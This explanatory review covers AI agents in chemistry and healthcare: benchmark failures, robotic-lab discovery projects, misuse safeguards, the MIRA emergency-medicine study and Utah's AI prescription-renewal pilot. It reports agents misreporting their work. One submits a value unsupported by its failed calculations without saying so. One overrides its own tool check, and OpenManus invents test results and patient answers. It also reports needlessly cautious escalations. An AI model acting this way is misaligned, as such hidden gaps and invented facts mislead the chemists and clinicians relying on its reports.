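The ranking also changed on the task of improving a reaction, where Ling-3.0-Flash came first despite being twelfth overall. In one common type of reaction, a simple additive, triphenylphosphine, gave the highest average yield in most of the tasks. The three models with the best overall scores started with more specialized alternatives and rarely tried it. Their preference for these alternatives seems to have steered them away from the cheapest option, which a random search would eventually have tried.

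Liu and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as GLM, DeepSeek, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-oss. They did not test the flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which would probably score higher than 0.545. Each model also ran in a simple loop, with no separate planner or second agent to check its work, and a better harness might raise the scores further.

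### How the agents failed

Liu and colleagues counted 9,587 answers that fell short of full marks and describe three ways in which such errors arose.

Models sometimes gave more weight to general expectations than to evidence about the specific reaction. When asked to predict the yield of a reaction with an unusual additive, GLM-5.3 considered whether the additive might disable the catalyst, but dismissed the idea as "speculative" and predicted 80%. The measured yield was 0.5%. For reactions with measured yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within 10 percentage points, and every model's predictions were too high on average. This is probably because chemists seldom publish failed reactions, so the models' training data contain far more about successful ones.

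In other cases, agents reported values that their calculations did not support. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations to find the energy difference between two shapes of a molecule, but the tool rejected four of them for exceeding the computing budget. The model wrote in its reasoning that the remaining results were not enough for its method. It then scaled a correction from the other shape to replace the missing results, and submitted 4.50 kilocalories per mole, twice the reference value. A chemist who saw only that number could not tell that half the calculations were missing.

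Agents also disregarded their own checks. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule from measurements, a tool reported that the model's preferred candidate had the wrong chemical formula, which rules a candidate out. The model still ranked it first, as the "most plausible real compound", and ranked a candidate with the right formula second. Seven of the design tasks had no solution, but the agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at them, sometimes after concluding that one of the constraints could not be met.

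A person or a program could catch many errors of the second and third kinds by comparing the answer with the tool results in the log. The first kind is harder to catch because nothing in the log contradicts the prediction. Only an experiment can show that the prediction is wrong, which is one reason to connect an agent to a laboratory.

### A better reaction: OpenAI and Molecule.one

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project with Molecule.one, a company that applies machine learning to chemistry. OpenAI supplied the language model, GPT-5.4. Molecule.one supplied Maria, a system that combines chemistry models with a robotic laboratory that runs large numbers of microliter-scale reactions.

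The goal was to improve one of several important types of reaction. The successful project focused on Chan–Lam coupling, which R&D World describes as a copper-mediated reaction for attaching ring-shaped groups to sulfonamides, a family of molecules common in medicines. The reaction had always given low yields with the sulfonamides in question. A more reliable version would help chemists, because they can test only the drug candidates they can make.

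The work was divided like this:

| Stage | GPT-5.4 | Maria and its laboratory | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Generated and ranked thousands of proposals | | Wrote the prompts, gave direction between rounds and chose four proposals |
| Plans | Wrote the high-level plan | Turned the plan into detailed laboratory instructions | Corrected details |
| Experiments | | Ran 10,080 reactions in two cycles | Prepared reagents and supplies |
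| Results | Interpreted the results and proposed follow-up experiments | Analyzed the raw data | |
| Checks | | | Repeated 14 reactions by hand and had outside chemists review the findings |

Jastrzębski, who led the project for Molecule.one, describes the first stage in more detail in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. The company's chemists gave GPT-5.4 general prompts asking whether some strategy could usefully improve some class of reaction. The model worked in three phases, and at the end of each, chemists read a short list of its highest-ranked proposals and wrote a new prompt to steer it. After the first phase, for instance, they told it to settle on the starting materials it had proposed. The idea that eventually worked began as a proposal about greener solvents, became a question about how the reaction proceeds, and changed again when the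 chemists asked for different reaction conditions.

That idea was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. Chemists had already used TEMPO to study this reaction's mechanism, but had not considered it as a general way to raise the yield. People made few changes to the experimental plan. The largest was to rule out a common solvent that might have reacted with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison.

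The first cycle of experiments showed that TEMPO was the only one of the ten oxidants tested that helped. The second cycle showed, among other things, that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well. Under the improved conditions, the average yield across all the combinations rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Human chemists then repeated the reaction at ordinary laboratory scale with 14 pairs of starting materials. The yield improved for 11 of them and more than doubled for eight.

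This is a real but modest improvement to a useful reaction. More than 60% of the combinations still gave yields of 30% or less. The repeats by hand are the most convincing evidence, because effects seen in very small reactions can disappear at a larger scale. But the chemists who did them were part of the project, and OpenAI acknowledges that independent laboratories still have to reproduce the result. Assessments by four outside experts who read the preprint supported the view that the finding was new.

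It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the language model. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 suggested that mild oxidants could improve the reaction. According to Jastrzębski, the system included TEMPO to learn about the mechanism, while predicting that it probably wouldn't help. He thinks that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and the discovery would never have happened. The two accounts are compatible, but Jastrzębski's gives the robots much more of the credit. A chemist doing three reactions every working day would need about 13 years to do 10,080, and having that many available made it easy to test ideas that seemed unlikely to work.

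A more precise answer would need comparisons that the project did not include. The same laboratory could have tested ideas from human chemists, or chosen its experiments with a statistical search like the one that guided a mobile robot in 2020. The model's published reasoning is also of limited help, because OpenAI released a rewritten version, which Jastrzębski describes as abridged. He also says the model's chemical reasoning was sometimes unclear or simplistic.

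OpenAI reports that experiments confirmed two of the other three proposals tested in the laboratory and disproved one. Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, was more cautious in XYZ.pl's *The race to build the AI scientist*, saying that one had been disproved, another remained undisclosed and the last needed a few more data points. Either way, this is a good record for research ideas, but people had picked all four tested proposals from the top of a list of thousands, and nobody knows how many of the others would have failed.

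OpenAI calls the process "near-autonomous" because of these human decisions. On Kumar and colleagues' laboratory scale, it fits L3, where people authorize the key steps. OpenAI also says the project does not show that AI can run a chemistry research program from end to end, or that the method will work for other reactions, other kinds of starting material or manufacturing. The work took three months, from the first prompt on March 4 until the results went to outside experts on June 4. Experiments probably took little of that time, since Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives the laboratory's capacity as 12,000 reactions a week, more than the project ran in total.

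### A new process in 31 days: Google DeepMind and Molecule.one

The second project was faster. On November 30, 2026, Molecule.one and Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 4 and Maria had devised and confirmed a new chemical process. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that this took 31 days and describes the process as a "one-pot" method for making carbon-linked structures of the kind found in drugs. In a one-pot method, every step happens in the same vessel.

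InternetUA (2026), which published a TechCrunch report in Ukrainian, gives the fullest account of the work. The report compares the project with two robotic laboratories from 2023, including Coscientist, that still needed scientists to supply the initial idea. In the new project, the companies wanted to know whether the AI could come up with an idea worth pursuing.

The researchers began on October 2 by asking Gemini 4 Argon and Maria for proposals. They narrowed the search from the start by suggesting promising new reagents and asking for a one-pot method, because it would cost less. Within three days the system had produced a detailed plan to join two common building blocks and then remove a single nitrogen atom, which would leave the two parts linked by a carbon-carbon bond. Chemists call such precise changes to the core of a molecule skeletal editing, and they find them very hard to do.

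On October 12 Maria spent half an hour planning 384 experiments, each with a different pair of starting materials, and human chemists adjusted the plans. The robots ran the experiments two days later. Maria took another six days to analyze the results, which were mostly bad. Some mixtures contained promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen atom was still there.

Human chemists tested the products and found out why. Two ingredients present in nearly all 384 experiments were incompatible. The team wrote that neither the people nor the AI had noticed this beforehand. The one experiment that had worked did not contain one of the two. The chemists ran a few more experiments themselves, then told the system to replace that ingredient and adjust the other conditions. The next set succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts. In one of the last runs, the reaction produced the intended change in six of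 seven attempts. By November 1 the results showed that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials.

Running many experiments helped less here than it had with TEMPO. The 384 experiments used different starting materials, but most failed because nearly all shared the same flaw. Running many experiments reduces the risk of being misled by bad luck with a particular molecule, but it doesn't help with a mistake repeated in every experiment. Chemists had to run their own tests to find the flaw, so the human contribution was larger than a short list of interventions might suggest. Without their diagnosis, the system might have worked out the problem from its one success, or it might have dropped a good idea.

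The team also reported that the AI had misrepresented some of the papers it cited. They said that more computing power might fix some of these shortcomings, but that the agents' methods also need work.

There is some outside evidence that the products are new. *chemeurope.com*, a news site for the chemical industry, reports in *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* that most of the exact products do not appear in two large catalogs of compounds, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0. The process can therefore make molecules that drug researchers could not have ordered from those catalogs. It will take years to find out whether any of them will make a good drug.

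Another limitation of both projects is that the companies that ran them sell the systems involved and chose which results to announce. Molecule.one licenses Maria to drug companies and AI developers, and advertises that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is plausible, given how badly general models predicted yields in Crucible Bench, but the company made the comparison itself.

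### Handling the equipment

Maria's laboratory was built for automation, but people still had to prepare its supplies. An ordinary laboratory is harder for a robot, which has to pick up tubes, load instruments and notice when something has gone wrong. If a tube lands in the wrong slot, the rest of the plan may no longer make sense.

*Labference* (2026), a benchmark published on November 2, tests whether a robot adapts to the results of its actions. Its environments draw on a library of simulated laboratory scenes. In one task, the robot has to put standard weights on a balance until they add up to a target. If the target is 200 grams and the balance reads 150, the robot should add 50 grams. If a weight misses the pan, the reading doesn't change, so the robot must rely on the balance rather than its memory of placing the weight.

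The benchmark scores the choice and the movement separately, because either can fail alone. The vision-language-action models tested, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, sometimes chose the wrong weight but moved it successfully. A system that used a GPT model to direct the robot chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight. It dropped weights, and it reasoned so slowly that the researchers doubt it would be practical in a working laboratory.

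Eight successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 45% and 97%, so the result is no basis for trusting or rejecting such a system. The difference between the two kinds of failure is more informative. Anyone watching would notice a dropped weight, but a wrong weight placed correctly looks like success and, in a real experiment, could give a false result that nobody notices.

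Agents do better when the equipment accepts written commands and the robot's movements are already programmed, as with the liquid-handling robot that Coscientist used. Crucible Bench tests a similar skill by having agents turn a written procedure into a structured protocol, which they can try out on a simulator of such a robot. All 14 models scored between 0.629 and 0.715, the smallest spread of any task. Even the weakest models can do most of this translation, but because the scores include partial credit, they don't show how many of the protocols would work from beginning to end.

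### Misuse and the precautions against it

The skills that help a chemist make a medicine could also help someone make something harmful. An agent adds to this concern because, besides answering questions, it can search, plan, correct its own mistakes and, with access to a laboratory, carry out the work. Developers have worried about this from the start. ChemCrow's tools included safety checks that stopped the work if a requested compound was a controlled chemical.

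OpenAI published the precautions it took in its project with Molecule.one. It limited the project to improving a known reaction for making drug-like molecules, and the experiments involved no toxins or chemical weapons. GPT-5.4 had already undergone relevant evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and OpenAI designed the system to refuse requests with harmful aims. Human chemists chose which proposals to test in the laboratory, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the equipment.

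OpenAI cautions against taking the results as evidence that the system could help with harmful chemistry. The project did not test this, so the results are not evidence either way.

The human controls are probably the strongest of these precautions, because they work even if the model fails to refuse. But they apply only to this project and this laboratory. If someone uses the same model elsewhere, the only safeguards are its refusals, any others its developer has added, and whatever checks the other laboratory or its suppliers make.

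Google DeepMind (2026) offers individual researchers an agent called Co-Scientist, which is unrelated to Carnegie Mellon's Coscientist. With many researchers using the agent at once, the company cannot have a chemist check every plan, so it relies more on software. It commissioned independent evaluations of how the agent might be misused in chemistry, biology and related fields, and used the findings to build classifiers, programs that flag unethical research goals and limit the release of unsafe information. The company's announcement gives no figures for how often the classifiers miss a harmful request or block a legitimate one.

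## Healthcare agents tested on past records and simulated patients

When an experiment fails, a chemistry agent can change the conditions and try again. An untested agent can't safely learn that way on patients, so researchers start with old medical records, invented cases and patients played by language models. Xu, Li and colleagues reviewed 223 studies in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (2026) and found that most of the research is still at this stage.

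In other respects, clinical work suits agents well. An emergency doctor may start with little more than a complaint such as stomach pain. The doctor asks questions, examines the patient and orders tests, choosing each step based on the last result, much as an agent does in its loop. A plain model that receives the whole case in one prompt doesn't have to decide what to find out, which is a hard part of the job. Most of the steps also go through the electronic health record (EHR), where a hospital stores patient data and places orders. To order a blood test, a doctor fills in a form there, and a model can supply the same information in a tool call.

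Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research*, suggests judging the evidence for clinical agents by how far it is from an action that affects a patient. Tests on past records and simulated patients are far from such an action, but they deserve a close look because many claims that an agent performs as well as a doctor are based on them.

### MIRA and its simulated hospital

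*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) reports one of the most complete of these tests. Its agent, MIRA, takes emergency cases from the first question to admission. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and calls another OpenAI model, o1-preview, to write its plans. Both are well behind the best current models.

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymized records from about 300,000 patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Ferber and colleagues selected 574 patients with one of eight conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), pancreatitis, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) or pancreatic cancer.

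MIRA worked in a sandbox, an environment where its orders could not reach a real hospital. The sandbox contained an electronic health record server that used FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. When MIRA requested a blood test, the server returned the result the Boston hospital had recorded for that patient in the first 24 hours.

MIRA had 11 tools. It could request a physical examination, laboratory tests, urine tests, microbiology tests and imaging, prescribe medicines, search for a procedure, order one, write a plan and admit the patient. The last tool looked up earlier medical history and was available only for pancreatic cancer. The tools offered more than 85,000 options in total, but more than 80,000 were procedure codes, which MIRA found by searching in ordinary words. It chose laboratory tests from a list of 246. The harness prevented the model from generating any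 option that wasn't listed, so MIRA couldn't order a test that doesn't exist, though it could still order the wrong one.

Another language model played the patient. It received the history of the illness from the real patient's discharge summary, with instructions to answer only from that text or say that it didn't know. When the researchers rephrased questions from the conversations, its new answer agreed with the old one in 99.4% of 622 cases. In 933 conversations, the simulated patient never revealed a diagnosis that a real patient would not yet have known. It also withheld the diagnosis in all 880 attempts to trick it.

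A case of appendicitis typically went like this:

1. MIRA received the patient's main symptom, as a triage desk would record it, and asked the patient about it.
2. It wrote an initial plan.
3. It requested a physical examination and read the findings.
4. It ordered blood tests, and then imaging.
5. It started the patient on medication.
6. It searched for the right operation and requested it.
7. It adjusted the medicines for the surgery.
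8. It admitted the patient with a diagnosis, which ended the run.

### Diagnosis, treatment and admission

MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's for 88.9% of the 574 patients. It was right in 146 of 148 appendicitis cases, but in only 77.6% of urinary tract infections and 72.4% of pneumonia cases. The physicians in the study also did worse on these two conditions, so the records may not always have contained enough information to determine the diagnosis.

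Four board-certified physicians from a German university hospital worked through 311 of the same cases, about 78 each. They questioned the same simulated patient and used the same tools through a program with checkboxes and text fields. They were right in 78.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for MIRA. A second group of four doctors still training in a specialty and two board-certified specialists was right in 71.1%. MIRA's lead was largest for pancreatitis, but it did no better than the board-certified physicians on pancreatic cancer.

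MIRA also requested more of the procedures that the hospital had recorded, 53.5% compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians. Neither figure is high, partly because some procedures only became necessary later in the patient's stay. When prescribing, MIRA followed medical guidelines an average of 35 percentage points more often than these physicians. For example, it was more likely to give intravenous fluids for pancreatitis. But it did not always follow the guidelines on antibiotics.

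A physician reviewed MIRA's treatment of 56 patients without knowing whether a person or MIRA had written the prescriptions. The physician found no dangerous drug interactions, no drugs to which the patient was allergic and no doses unsafe for the patient's kidneys. These results are good, but with only 56 patients, the true rate of dangerous interactions could still be as high as about 6%.

The physician also checked each of the 468 prescriptions and found the dose right in 97.6% of them. The most common mistake was the route (such as by mouth or into a vein), which was wrong in 15 prescriptions. That rate is low, but each patient had about eight prescriptions, so up to a quarter of patients could have had one with the wrong route.

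Every patient in the main set of cases had been admitted to hospital, so those cases couldn't show whether MIRA would send the right people home. To test that, the researchers wrote 80 new cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. They created these by varying only 20 real cases, so the test was narrower than the number of cases suggests. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, along with nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Admitting patients unnecessarily is safer than wrongly sending them home, but it would take up hospital beds.

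Ferber and colleagues also changed the simulated patient's behavior or background in six ways, for example by making the patient very anxious or able to speak only German. They call MIRA's performance stable because none of the changes had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. That seems generous, since accuracy fell by 10 percentage points across 80 patients when they varied the patient's sex. The drop may have been chance, but the test was too small to rule out a serious problem.

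### What the comparison with physicians shows

The comparison shows that an agent built on a 2024 model could use a realistic set of hospital tools in a sensible order and usually reach the right diagnosis. It is much weaker evidence that MIRA diagnoses better than the physicians.

The way the physicians used the simulator may explain part of MIRA's lead. They requested only 28.3% of the blood measurements that the Boston hospital had made, compared with 51.1% for MIRA. Doctors normally order blood tests in panels, such as a full blood count, but the researchers had left panels out to make the task harder for the agent. A model can list twenty tests as easily as it writes a sentence, while a doctor has to find and tick twenty boxes in an unfamiliar program. The researchers tried to make the program resemble a commercial EHR, and they gave the physicians unlimited turns while MIRA had 20.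 Even so, the physicians probably diagnosed some patients with less information than they would have gathered at work.

The researchers kept only patients whose diagnosis on leaving the hospital matched the one they had received in the emergency department. This sensibly made sure that the early data contained the answer, but it excluded patients whose illness had at first looked like something else, for whom a second opinion would be most valuable. All the patients had one of eight conditions, whereas an emergency department sees hundreds, along with many people who have nothing serious.

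For the patients who remained, the discharge diagnosis was a fairly reliable standard for judging MIRA's diagnoses. Another physician reviewed 90 randomly chosen cases and agreed with the discharge diagnosis in all of them. But a match shows only that MIRA named the right condition. The records don't show how patients would have fared under MIRA's orders, or what a test would have found if nobody ordered it at the time. Simulated patients also don't get worse after the wrong drug, so MIRA never had to notice that a treatment was failing.

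All the records came from one American hospital, and GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely, because researchers must register to get the data, but they can't rule it out and suggest treating the results as a possible upper bound on performance. They don't recommend handing whole cases to an agent, and expect hospitals to begin with narrower tasks under a physician's review, such as listing the medicines a patient already takes. MIRA found 95.2% of the medicines listed in the records.

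Google's AMIE, described in *Nature* on the same day, addresses one of the gaps by following patients over several visits. According to a *China Science Daily* news report, *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (冯, 2026), the consultations were again simulated, and AMIE matched 21 general practitioners at managing illness in 100 scenarios and chose treatments and tests more precisely.

### Simulated patients and real people

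The checks on MIRA's simulated patient showed that its answers were faithful to the record, but not that it behaved like a person in pain, who may forget when the symptoms began or leave out something embarrassing. The record is also tidier than a conversation, because a doctor wrote it up after the patient had gone home. Ferber and colleagues reply that an unusually coherent patient would help MIRA and the physicians equally. That argument supports the comparison only if a confusing patient would also hinder both equally, which may not be true because doctors have years of practice with such patients.

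The best evidence on this problem comes from a study of ordinary chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult GPT-4o or one of two other models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

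When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people who didn't consult them. The transcripts suggest two reasons. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Models also often mentioned a relevant condition that the user then didn't include in the answer.

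Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each person. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. Their answers were also too uniform. When choosing where to seek help, they were right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The scenarios that were easy for simulated users were not the ones that real people found easy. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated, so the simulation could not have been used to predict which conversations would go wrong.

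MIRA might not show the same drop, because it leads the interview as a doctor would, and its patient only has to answer questions, not choose between possible diagnoses. The participants in Britain were also healthy people acting out a scenario. But the study shows that a simulation can look realistic and still be badly wrong about how people behave, and only a trial with real patients can correct that error.

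### What calculators add

MIRA's results don't show how much its tools contributed, because the researchers did not test the same model without them. Studies of clinical calculators show the effect of tools more clearly. These calculators are formulas or scoring rules that estimate risk from a few facts about a patient. CURB-65, for example, helps doctors decide whether to admit someone with pneumonia. It gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over.

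Goodell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, compared three ways to help models with 48 clinical calculations over 10,000 trials: letting them retrieve relevant documents, run their own code or call a calculator made for the task. The dedicated calculators worked best, cutting wrong answers from 88% to 16% for a LLaMa model and from 64% to 4.8% for a GPT model. The team explains in *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math* that doctors seldom do these calculations in their heads either. Most existing calculators are websites made for people, so the team built a set that models could call.

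The result is older, but plain models still made many such mistakes after it appeared. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists a score of 34.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025, on a different set of calculations. It points out that a model must extract the right values from the patient's notes and then recall the exact formula. A calculator supplies the formula and does the arithmetic, but the model still has to give it the right values.

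Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *AgentMD*, an agent that makes its own calculators. GPT-4 read summaries of medical papers and turned the risk scores it found into 2,164 small programs. Given a patient, the agent searches this collection, picks a calculator, fills in the values and interprets the result. On 350 multiple-choice questions, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, reached 54.6% with the calculators, so on this task adding calculators helped more than using the better model.

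Jin and colleagues then ran the agent on 698 real notes from an emergency department, using 16 calculators that physicians had chosen. For each calculator, physicians reviewed the five patients whom the agent had ranked as most at risk. Where the calculator was at least partly suitable for the patient, they judged only 52.3% of the calculations fully correct and another 28.5% partly correct. Unlike exam questions, real notes often lack values that a calculator needs, and the agent sometimes made incorrect assumptions about them. This particularly affected the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem partly from a blood test for troponin. If an agent assumes that a missing troponin result was normal, the score may come out too low, and a clinician who sees only the score can't tell that the result was assumed.

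The calculators can also be wrong. In a sample of 100, reviewers found the logic correct in 87.6% of their assessments. Ahn warns that an agent with a faulty tool can quickly repeat the same error across many patients. A hospital would therefore do better with a few checked calculators than with two thousand unchecked ones.

### Agents compared with plain models

General-purpose agents have shown smaller gains. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested OpenManus, an open-source agent system that can browse the web, run code and edit files. They ran it on Meta's Llama-4 and compared it with Llama-4 alone.

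Two of the text-only tests used AgentClinic, a benchmark in which the model being tested plays a doctor while other models play the patient and report test results. The doctor has 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. The other text-only tests used difficult written questions. In tests with medical images, no version of OpenManus did significantly better than Llama-4.

| Test | Llama-4 alone | Best version of OpenManus | Tokens used by that version, compared with Llama-4 |
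|---|---|---|---|
| 214 simulated consultations based on exam cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 12 times as many |
| 200 simulated consultations based on hospital records | 21.0% | 28.0% | 12 times as many |
| 862 hard multiple-choice questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 106 times as many |
| 222 very hard biology and medicine questions | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14 times as many |

Only the gain on the multiple-choice questions was statistically significant, and GPT-4.1, another plain model, did almost as well on those, at 28.8%. On the exam cases, the original OpenManus scored 48.1%, slightly below Llama-4. Its score rose to 56.5%, ahead of Llama-4, after the researchers rewrote its instructions for medical work, and to 60.3% when they also encouraged it to use its tools. The average case then took 69 seconds instead of 32, which hardly matters in a clinic, but it also used twelve times as many tokens, which could make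 cost a concern.

These results are compatible with the large gains from calculators, which do something that models do badly. In the consultations, AgentClinic let Llama-4 alone question the patient and ask for test results, so by most definitions it was already something of an agent. OpenManus mainly added web search, which may often return what the model already knows. Its most active version searched about ten times per case. Llama-4 dates from 2025, and newer models might make better use of the same tools.

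The 200 consultations in the second row of the table also put MIRA's score in perspective. They came from MIMIC-IV, the same database as MIRA's cases, and some of the same researchers worked on both studies. The best agent got 28.0% right, while MIRA got 88.9%. Much of the gap is probably because the 200 patients all had different diagnoses, whereas MIRA's 574 patients had only eight diagnoses among them. The two systems also used different models, tools and simulated patients, so no single cause explains the gap.

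Liu, Carrero and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning and found many invented facts. An agent would ask the patient a question and then assume the answer, or make up the result of a test it had not requested. The most accurate version of OpenManus invented facts 461 times in the 214 exam cases. A filter, itself a language model, stopped most of these from being treated as fact, but the rest affected the diagnosis in 77 cases. Yet the agent was not significantly less accurate in those cases. The researchers suggest that an invented fact may have prompted it to gather more information. In a working EHR, though, a made-up potassium level could end up in the patient's record, where the next doctor would take it for a measurement.

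## Healthcare agents in pilots with patients and hospital staff

MIRA could place orders only inside a sandbox. In Utah, however, patients have been able to ask an AI system to renew a prescription since January 2026, and a real pharmacy then dispenses the medicine. The system comes from Doctronic, a company that offers free health information through a chatbot and video visits with its doctors for $39. The state has published the contract, a status report and its replies to critics, so outsiders can check in some detail how the pilot works.

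The system is meant to renew routine prescriptions on its own. But the published results cover Phase 1, in which a licensed clinician had to authorize every renewal.

### What Utah allowed

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorize a prescription renewal. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive particular state rules so that a company can test a technology. The terms for Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

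The system can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people can misuse them. It can renew only about 190 common drugs, including metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression, several contraceptives and many blood pressure pills.

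A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the old label or the pill bottle, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
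4. The chatbot asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case, which means handing it to a physician.

Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and Doctronic has to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI system. Doctronic calls the product a "multi-agent AI system", but the steps come in a fixed order, so it is probably closer to a workflow under Anthropic's definition. The model has the most freedom in step 4, where it could fail to ask a follow-up question and miss the fact that should have stopped the renewal.

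Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits as evidence that the system was ready. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, and it tested a different task, which included diagnosing new problems such as a sore throat. A patient renewing a prescription for a blood pressure pill after six years needs a check on whether anything has changed.

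### Who signs in each phase

| Phase | Patients | Who authorizes a routine renewal | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | A physician | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | The system | Every decision, after the fact |
| 3 | Everyone after that | The system | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Physicians decide the escalated cases in all three phases.

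Press accounts give different numbers from the signed agreement. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviewed decisions, a much stricter test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in Phase 2, which would be a weaker check than the agreement requires. The agreement is the better guide, though the director of the Office can amend the safety plan in writing.

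With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients works out to little more than one per drug. Most patients will probably be taking a few very common medicines, so Phase 1 could end with no cases for some of the other drugs.

The agreement also sets no figure that Doctronic has to reach before physicians stop checking renewals in advance. It lists the rate at which physicians agree with the AI as a "benchmark", but state officials would have to judge whether the results were good enough.

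In Phases 2 and 3, a renewal might still carry a clinician's name. One clause protects clinicians working for Doctronic from state discipline when they act only as a renewal's "named prescriber", relying on the AI and having no direct contact with the patient. The name would therefore not show that anyone had considered the case before the pharmacy received the prescription.

Phase 1 lasted longer than the company seems to have expected. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, found that physicians were still reviewing every order, though Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare still placed the program in Phase 1 seven months after it began. The agreement's original 12-month term ended in late October 2026 and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

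### The first results

The state released results for the first five months. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information. Reviewers considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

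| What the AI did | What the reviewing physician thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalated | Found it overly cautious | 87 |

When the first reviewer wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. If that figure refers to the recommended renewals, the second reviewer accepted about 43 of the 65 in the table, and neither physician would have approved the other 22 or so yet.

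The better count of the AI's mistakes, 65 or 22, depends on how much weight the second opinion deserves. Physicians disagree about borderline cases, and Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with one another. But as reported, the second review covered only cases the first physician had objected to, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A second look at some of the 655 approved renewals might have found a few that the first reviewer should have stopped.

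The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell and the chatbot never asked about one, both physicians could approve the renewal without knowing about it. In the study of chatbot users in Britain, people often left out important facts. The results are therefore better evidence about the AI's decisions than about its interviews.

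All the reviewers in these results were Doctronic physicians. They may have been fair, but the company benefits from a high agreement rate, and a reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first may find it easier to agree than to assess the case from scratch. In a commentary summarized in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello noted that Utah had planned no independent evaluation, though the state has since commissioned one.

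Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase 1 was meant to cover 250 patients and had not finished, so the results probably come from at most about 250 people, some of whom made two or three requests. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals. With 180 cases, an observed agreement rate of 91% is compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 94%.

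The results also apply only to the system as it was in those five months. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that it knows which escalations physicians found unnecessary. That could save patients time, but it could also lead the system to approve some requests like the 193 it was right to escalate, and the 91% figure would not cover those approvals.

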